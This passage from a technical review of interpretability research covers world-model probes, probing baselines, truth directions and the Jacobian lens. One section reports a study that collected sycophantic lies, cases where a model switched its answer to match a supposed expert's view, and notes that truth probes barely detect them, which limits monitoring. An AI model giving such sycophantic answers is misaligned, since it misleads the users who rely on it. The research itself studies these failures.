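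The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later spread into more dimensions again and the predictions improved. A researcher who examined the network early would have found a model that wrongly treated the five processes as unrelated.

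All this timing evidence comes from networks trained on hidden Markov models and similar processes. The main experiments on Othello used fully trained networks, so they don't show whether the representation of the board forms before or after the network starts predicting legal moves.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network whose next-token predictions are always legal, and never leave out a legal option, must have captured the rules of its world. But nearly perfect predictions don't imply nearly correct rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

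They therefore test longer continuations in two ways. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

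| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states, distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns of results look excellent, and the first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The other columns show that the models often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others on flyovers. They also made a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so random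 mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

Because of the faulty map, detours caused many trips to fail. The researchers sometimes replaced the chosen turn with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, provided the destination could still be reached. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model completed 66% of its trips, down from 99%. With 10% replaced, it completed 6%, while the random-walk model still completed more than 90%.

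The probe's 91% accuracy showed that the activations contained the taxi's position, but not that the network had learned where each turn leads.

The results for Othello-GPT were similarly split. The version trained on random games passed both tests and kept making legal moves after detours. A version trained on championship games failed, although the two had looked alike under standard probes. Random training data covers many unusual states, which probably helps. There were also many more random games than championship games, but quantity can't be the whole explanation. The taxi model with altered street lengths had 31 million training routes and as many parameters as the random-walk model, yet it did about as badly as the much smaller shortest-route model.

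Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried another approach. If a network has learned how a world works, it should easily learn new tasks that depend on the same facts. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The correct law, with m₁ and m₂ for the masses of the planet and its sun and r for the distance between them, is

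F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network predicted forces poorly. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

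This shows that accurate forecasts don't guarantee an understanding of forces, but the network may still have had some world model. The simulation ignored the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was a fixed ellipse. A network could continue an ellipse from its shape, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical, and the training task didn't require it to compute a force. The test also depends on further training, so it measures what the network readily learns next, and the network's activations may contain more than that.

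How Vafa and colleagues encoded positions may also have contributed to the failure. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so two neighbouring points could start out with unrelated representations. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to their study, argues that a network can't learn any world model of the orbits unless nearby points have similar representations. The reply therefore has the network predict positions as continuous numbers, and also recommends training it to cope with noise. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous numbers but kept the bins because they gave better forecasts. If the reply is right, the choice that improved the forecasts made the physics harder to learn, and the failure is stronger evidence about this training setup than about transformers in general.

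Their results on Othello are harder to explain away. They gave every board a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves gave matching labels for 70% of such pairs, compared with 71% for one that started from random weights. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves, even when the discs were different. Yet linear probes had correctly read almost every disc from Othello-GPT's activations. Both results can be true if the activations contain the whole board but further training mostly uses the features that matter for the next move.

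### From toy data to large models

Language models can also learn a new hidden Markov model from their prompt, without any change to their weights. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 symbols written with the letters F, Q and V. The sequences came from 40 different processes, most of them invented for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear maps from the activations recovered the correct beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing the belief in the activations moved the predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

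The belief-state account therefore extends beyond networks trained on a single process. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. Changing a belief often changes the next-symbol probabilities too, so their interventions may have affected predictions only through those probabilities. When they changed beliefs without changing these probabilities, they could still read the change at later layers, but they could not establish whether it affects predictions of symbols further ahead.

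They also found that, as with the five-legged dog, the models' activations contained readable information that their output did not fully reflect. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five symbols. In most cases, a separate readout trained on a model's internal activations predicted the next symbol better than the model itself did.

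Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so there is nothing to check a reading against. Shai and colleagues (2024) used processes with three to five hidden states. They expect that the beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a large model would have to compress them, and it is unclear what would be lost. Toy networks also learn a single consistent world from almost unlimited data, whereas a language model learns from millions of overlapping and contradictory sources. It may have a coherent model of some subjects and a patchwork of shortcuts for others, and we can't determine which subjects are which from success on Othello.

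We also can't learn much from these experiments about overriding a learned prior. The small networks receive no instructions, and they don't pursue goals of their own, as an agent trained to plan might. The models in Balcells and colleagues' study did adopt new rules from their prompts, but they needed thousands of symbols to do it, whereas a user who asks a model to ignore what it knows about dogs usually gives it one sentence. The models in the study also probably had no strong expectations already about strings of F, Q and V.

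## What probes find in large language models

With large language models, researchers are limited to individual recorded facts, such as where a city is or when somebody died. They can train a probe to predict such a fact from a model's activations, then compare its predictions with the record.

### How a probing study works

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta, for information about geography and history. For geography, they ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models and saved the activation at each name's last token at every layer. They then used some of the places to fit a linear map from activations to latitude and longitude, and tested it on the rest.

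Put the saved activations in a table A, with one row per place, and the true coordinates in a table Y. The probe is a table of weights W, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions AW. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty matters because an activation in the largest Llama-2 model is 8,192 numbers long, so a probe for latitude alone has 8,192 weights and could memorise much of its training data.

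On the held-out places, this model's probe reached an R² of 0.91. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0, and predictions worse than that score below 0. The probes' R² was 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Non-linear probes did little better. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but adding ten random tokens before the name made the probe's predictions less accurate.

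These scores are high, but a probe can score well in at least two ways even if the model has no map. The probe may have learned the task itself from its training examples, or the text may give the answer away.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained each probe a second time on meaningless labels. The real task was to assign every word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random category, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label.

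selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues point out that low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent.

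*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real language. In a control task, "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is a lookup table. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

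It is sensible to design a control around the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to try to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control.

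Selectivity can also show when a property becomes readable during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 properties of words and grammar through 19 stages in the training of two small language models. Selectivity usually rose and then levelled off. The paper also measured how sensitive the training loss was to changes along each property's directions. For most properties, this sensitivity first peaked before selectivity rose fastest. For some, it peaked again much later, so training may still affect a concept after its probe score levels off.

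### Maps, timelines and spatial relations

The standard control task is nearly useless for place names. Each name appears only once, so a probe that memorises random labels in training can't use them on new names, and almost any probe would look selective. The concern here is that the probe's results may reflect the text.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well the same facts can be predicted from the input alone. For places, Garg used only short strings of letters from the names. Endings such as "-stan" hint at location, and this spelling baseline reached an R² of 0.61 for the world. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model reached 0.91, which closes (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. For New York City, the spelling baseline scored 0.33, about the same as the best probe, so the published result is no evidence that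 the models have a map of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised another concern about the world map, which the spelling baseline doesn't address. If the activations indicated only which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's position from the training labels and put every place at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving one country at a time out of the probes' training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model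 represents geography in its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into real ones.

By contrast, a model has to work out the spatial relations in a described scene from the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because words such as "above" state it directly.

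If the model represents space geometrically, the direction for "below" should be the reverse of the one for "above", and "above" plus "right" should give "diagonally above and right". At a late layer, the directions for "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees away from being exact opposites, so they were nearly unrelated. When the researchers reduced the activations to the three dimensions along which they varied most, the gap shrank to 6 degrees. The sum of the directions for two relations was 67 degrees from the direction for the combined relation in the full space, and 6 degrees from it in the reduced one. The activations therefore seem to contain a small, orderly spatial part, although close alignment is more likely to occur by chance in three dimensions than in thousands.

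### The same readings from word associations

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran published probing studies with static word embeddings in place of a language model's activations. These embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". For a name or a sentence, Barenholtz averaged the numbers for its words, which discards their order, and then applied the same kind of probe as the original study.

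This is close to a direct test of the condition that Li and colleagues set for a learned world model, that no equally simple function could read it from the input. On Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, the averaged embeddings predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84. Roughly half of the variation was therefore available from word associations. Places further east, for instance, had names whose embeddings were closer to British spellings such as "organising". (Garg's spelling baseline did about as well on coordinates, with more flexible probes, so it isn't clear how much of this depends on meaning.)

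Averaging the vectors of the words in a name is crude, because two places with the same name get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, each of which is about a specific place or person. The table compares the two methods on the items that have article vectors.

| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Order within countries: r | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
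|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on dates, as measured by R². The comparison favors the article vectors, because a language model has to work out which place a name refers to from the name alone. Pythia's typical error is also half that of the article vectors, a difference in precision that R² does not show.

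Barenholtz then found that most of the language models' advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country alone would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation r between predicted and true positions was low for every representation, though highest for Llama-2. None of the representations put people from the same century in a meaningful order.

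Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that Llama-2 contains some local geography that the static embeddings do not, at least not in linear form. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. This is presumably because fitting a probe to the whole world mostly improves how well it places countries, not places within them. When Barenholtz also removed the part that static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

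No representation passed the hardest test, which was to predict locations or dates from a region or period missing from the probe's training data. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the typical error in longitude for American places was over 140 degrees for both language models and embeddings. When a whole period of history was left out, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average date, and the embeddings did worse than guessing. Predicting an unseen continent requires a probe to extrapolate beyond all its training examples, so failure doesn't rule out a map, but it does mean that high scores on random held-out places are weak evidence for one.

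### Pain, emotion and the user's identity

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to claims about internal states. One study had found a direction in 25 open models that separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline, averaged word embeddings, reached 0.85 to 0.88. It did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the language models could make.

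Another study had found emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories written without naming the emotion, as instructed. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used similar ones that a different model had written about 12 emotions. The embeddings identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still convey desperation through events such as an arrest, a lost job and a wife leaving.

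Garg found the same weakness in probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a simple classifier given only the conversation's words reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes.

The models may still have such representations. The two studies that Barenholtz reanalysed, on pain and emotion, also changed the models' activations and reported effects on behaviour, which a word-embedding baseline can't test. But the probe scores alone are weak evidence that a model represents pain as anything more than a topic.

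### Truth

To build a truth probe, researchers label statements as true or false and look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups. A direction that worked on every statement would come close to the honest reporter that ARC was looking for.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, so they consistently rated true statements as false. A direction that tracked whether the city and country belong together would produce this result. From the middle layers on, the probes classified negated sentences well, which suggests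 that the model combines the fact with the "not" somewhere between the early and middle layers.

Probes are worse at detecting whether a claim is true when working it out takes several steps. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities were in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether those claims were true, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. On arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

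The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction they found was almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. A probe fitted on plain statements may therefore give wrong results when the prompt asks the model to check them, which makes it harder to study how instructions compete with priors.

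Truth probes can nevertheless detect more than wording. Garg reanalysed probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes were 97% accurate on the translations, while a classifier trained on the text of the number comparisons scored 49%, no better than chance. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes largely kept working when the register changed but failed on negation and on a different collection of texts.

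*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a general truth direction, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four. But they barely beat chance at detecting sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a question, asked it again on behalf of a supposed expert who favoured another answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer.

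Arguably, some of these are not lies. An expert's opinion is evidence, and if it really changed the model's estimate of the right answer, a good truth probe should not flag the answer as a lie. Ying and colleagues also trained one linear probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. A probe's failure to transfer between kinds therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists. However, finding that direction took labelled examples of every kind of lie, and somebody monitoring a model for an unfamiliar kind won't have examples of it.

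### Predicting activations from properties

Many properties occur together, and an ordinary probe can't separate them. Most words belong mainly to one grammatical category, so a probe that seems to read grammar may only be identifying the word. Probe accuracies for different properties also aren't comparable. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time, but we can't infer from these figures which has more influence on the activations.

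In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from a list of properties, and they measure the share of variance it fails to explain, 1 − R². They then refit the probe without one property and see how much that share grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 0.40 with the full list, 0.43 without grammar and 0.55 without word identity. Grammar then explains 0.03 of the variance that the other properties on the list cannot. If dropping grammar had changed nothing, an ordinary probe might be able to read grammar from the activation only because grammar correlates with word identity.

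In BERT, an older text model, leaving out grammar increased the unexplained part, so the model seems to represent grammar in addition to words. In wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity, although the speaker was easier to decode. This difference between contribution and ease of decoding was greatest in a version trained further to recognise speakers. Its top layers contained almost nothing except speaker identity by this measure, but an ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from them with moderate success.

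The result depends on which properties are on the list, because a property that was left out can't be compared with the others, and one described with more numbers has an advantage. A property's share of an activation also doesn't show how much it affects the output, since a model could base its answer on a direction that accounts for hardly any of the variation.

### Which standards a probe can meet

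Probing can show that a property is decodable if researchers also report how well the input alone predicts it. By this standard, the evidence is good for rough world geography and the truth of simple statements, but poor for the layout of New York City. The probe that counted the legs of five-legged dogs needs a similar comparison, perhaps with a classifier trained only to detect traces of image editing.

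Researchers can tell whether a probe's readings stay correct on a new kind of input only by testing it on that kind. The truth probes passed some severe tests, such as the move from numbers to Spanish, but failed when a sentence contained "not" or a list had five items instead of two. Their original scores gave little indication of which changes would make them fail.

Probe scores can't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged about their own maps. Ying and colleagues found that adding their general truth direction to the model's activations made its answers slightly worse, while adding directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The model may therefore not rely on the direction that predicts truth most broadly.

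## What changes when a representation is altered

Researchers usually use ablation, steering or patching to test whether a model uses a decoded property. Ablation removes a direction from the activation, steering adds more of it, and patching replaces its strength with the strength from another run. For example, if the direction for "dog" is again d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (7, 1), the strength of "dog" is h · d = 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.

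| Intervention | Formula | New activation | Strength of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h · d)d | (4, −3) | 0 |
| Steering by two units | h + 2d | (8.2, 2.6) | 7 |
| Patching from a run where the strength is 1 | h + (1 − 5)d | (4.6, −2.2) | 1 |

If ablating "dog" changes the answer, the answer depended on something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may still have used "dog", because later layers can restore what researchers removed, as Othello-GPT's later layers did with its discs. Steering shows what a direction can do to the output, though a strong push may create activations that never occur in normal use. Patching at least inserts a strength that occurred in a real run. Researchers can also predict its effect more precisely, since the answer should change to the one that fits the other run. They also need to repeat each edit with an unrelated direction for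 comparison, because almost any large change disturbs a network.

Editing a representation this way requires a direction. A probe supplies one, but only for a labelled property, and the model may not use the direction that best predicts the label. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead derives its directions from how activations affect the words the model produces.

### How the Jacobian lens works

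Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of its own Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose researchers nudge the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The remaining layers are complicated, but their response to a small enough nudge is nearly proportional to it:

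change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The expression in square brackets is a Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th final number changes per unit change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. The position t′ can be t itself or any later one, because attention carries information forward.

These slopes depend on the text. Strengthening "spider" might push the model towards "eight" in a question about legs and towards "venom" in a question about bites. In both, it might also make the word "spider" slightly more likely. To keep the shared effect and cancel the others, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over all pairs of positions in a thousand prompts:

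J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

This one table then stands in for all the layers after ℓ:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

W is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token. Norm is the rescaling normally applied before W, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Each token also has its own row in the product W J(ℓ), called its J-lens vector, which is the direction that researchers add, remove or swap.

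An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the final scoring step directly to a middle layer. This assumes that every layer stores information in the same way. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" in the first of two numbers, while the final layer stores "has" in the first and "spider" in the second. For an activation of (3, 0), the logit lens gives "has" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. If the layers in between swap the two numbers, J(ℓ) swaps them too. Ignoring the rescaling, the activation becomes (0, 3), so "has" scores 0 and "spider" scores 3.

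*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face walkthrough, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and gave words such as "been" and "not" at earlier layers. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

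The tuned lens also uses one table per layer, but researchers train each table to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer. They also cite earlier work that redirected a model's answers by editing along logit-lens directions. Barez and colleagues' claim that the logit and tuned lenses are of little use for intervention is therefore too strong for the logit lens.

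### Replacing a spider with an ant

A lens reading could be a by-product of a decision that the model makes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, compares such a reading to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing a scoreboard wouldn't change the game, so the researchers changed what the lens reads to see whether the model's answer would change too.

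Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens showed "spider" at middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activations.

The two J-lens vectors overlap, so a simple weighted sum would count part of "spider" as "ant". The method therefore finds the two coordinates c that together best reproduce the activation's component in the plane of these vectors. With V for the table whose columns are the two vectors, and V⁺ for its pseudoinverse, which does this fitting,

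c = V⁺h
new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

In a stream of three numbers, "spider" might be (1, 0, 0) and "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation of (5.6, 0.8, 7) then contains five units of "spider", one unit of "ant" and a 7 that belongs to neither. (The simple weighted sum for "ant" would have been 4.) Swapping the two amounts leaves one unit of "spider" and five of "ant", which gives (4, 4, 7). The 7 doesn't change, so whatever else the activation represents should mostly survive.

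Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange at every position in the prompt and let the run continue. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, because something in the later layers had retrieved the number of legs for the animal the researchers had inserted.

The "ant" vector might have worked only because it contained a little of "six". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, in different ranges of layers. If the animal swap had relied on a hidden "six", both swaps should have worked at the same depth, but the animal swap typically took effect about 17% earlier. A hidden answer is also hard to reconcile with the results for countries, where the same swap of "France" for "China" made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

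### What a failed swap means

On 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the concept in that step for a random one of the same kind made the answer matching the new concept rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested whether one vector works in many different questions, using sixteen functions, such as the capital of a country, with twelve pairs of concepts for each. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled its strength.

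These rates are far too high for the vectors to be irrelevant, but many swaps failed. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked well for countries, which were strongly present, but badly for number words, which were weakly present. The model may compute with small numbers in some other part of its activations, or it may use a representation of "five" that the J-lens vector for the word "five" doesn't match, and a failed swap would look the same in either case.

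The arithmetic of the swap may also explain some of the failures. Swapping coordinates of 5 and 1 changes each by 4, but swapping 1.2 and 1 changes each by only 0.2. A weakly present concept therefore gets a weak edit, which would explain why doubling the strength helped.

Researchers could learn more by finding a direction for "five" another way, such as from the average difference between activations for fives and for other numbers. If swapping along that direction worked, the lens had missed the model's representation. If it also failed, the question would remain unresolved. The problem affects the five-legged dog test because a leg count is a small number. For now, a J-lens swap that failed to change "four" to "five" would provide little evidence about whether the model had used its count.

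### A small part of the activation with a large effect

The J-lens has many thousands of vectors, one per token, so some mixture of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of human consciousness is a small shared store whose contents many brain processes can use. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

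One experiment measured how much of a concept lies in the J-space. It recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The result was then split into a mixture of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

Researchers tested the J-space part and the remainder of each concept by asking the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every position in the text, they swapped the model's choice for another item from the same category. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials when they swapped pure J-lens vectors, 59% when they swapped the J-space parts, and 5% when they swapped the remainders. Swapping the remainders had no effect when the researchers also held the relevant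 J-lens coordinates at their original values.

For this comparison, the researchers scaled every edit to the same size. Unscaled, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, because length is proportional to the square root of variance. The experiment shows that the J-space part affects the answer much more for its size, but it doesn't measure exactly how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. The effect on what the model says is also partly due to selection, because the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on words.

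Reasoning is a fairer test because the way the vectors are constructed doesn't guarantee that they will affect a silent intermediate step. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The J-space part of each direction held 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed. Ablating the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but left many simpler tasks almost unaffected.

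### What the averaging keeps and loses

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that can be expressed as a single token. "Prompt injection", an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The J-lens also produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Some readings make no sense. Most readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the method fails there.

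Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason why it might fail. The averaged Jacobian equals the best linear prediction of the model's final activations, averaged over the current and later positions, if the activations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve, in many dimensions). Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose the later layers cube a single number h, so the slope at any point is 3h². If h follows a standard bell curve, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

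In the open model Qwen3-8B, the errors from this mismatch and from the curvature of the later layers were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. This is consistent with the noisy readings from early layers, but it doesn't show that those layers contain anything worth reading. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total strength. Averaging over only the strongest 10–20% of positions made the lens better at finding the correct intermediate concept, so some failed readings probably come from how researchers compute the average.

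Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the activations of real transformers are far from a bell curve, because a few values are vastly larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include an error term for this, so the disagreement is mainly about how accurate the approximation is. Ostrow and colleagues also warn that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. In four open models, the average had a different pattern of strengths from the Jacobians for individual inputs.

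They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction v of length one is a product:

‖Jv‖ = a × ρ(position) × ρ(context)

A direction's prominence in the lens is the product of three factors: the average size of the response to a nudge along that direction, the share of the response that remains after averaging over later positions, and the share that remains after averaging over contexts. With invented numbers, a direction with an effect of 10 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9, while a direction with an effect of 2 and shares of 0.9 and 0.9 scores 1.62 and is therefore more prominent. A concept that strongly raises an output in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would not appear in the lens at all, because its effects would cancel in the average.

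The product doesn't depend on how much activations vary along v, so directions with a small share of the variance can still dominate the lens. It also suggests that the lens is poorly suited to concepts whose effects an instruction changes, as in Ostrow and colleagues' example of telling a model that today is opposite day. They tested the theory on small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, where it mostly predicted which hidden states the lens would rank highest. They haven't tested these rankings in a large language model.

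### Tests on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated them on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer, while Ouro and Huginn run the same layers several times. The table shows the share of swaps that succeeded and how often each model answered the two-step questions correctly without a swap.

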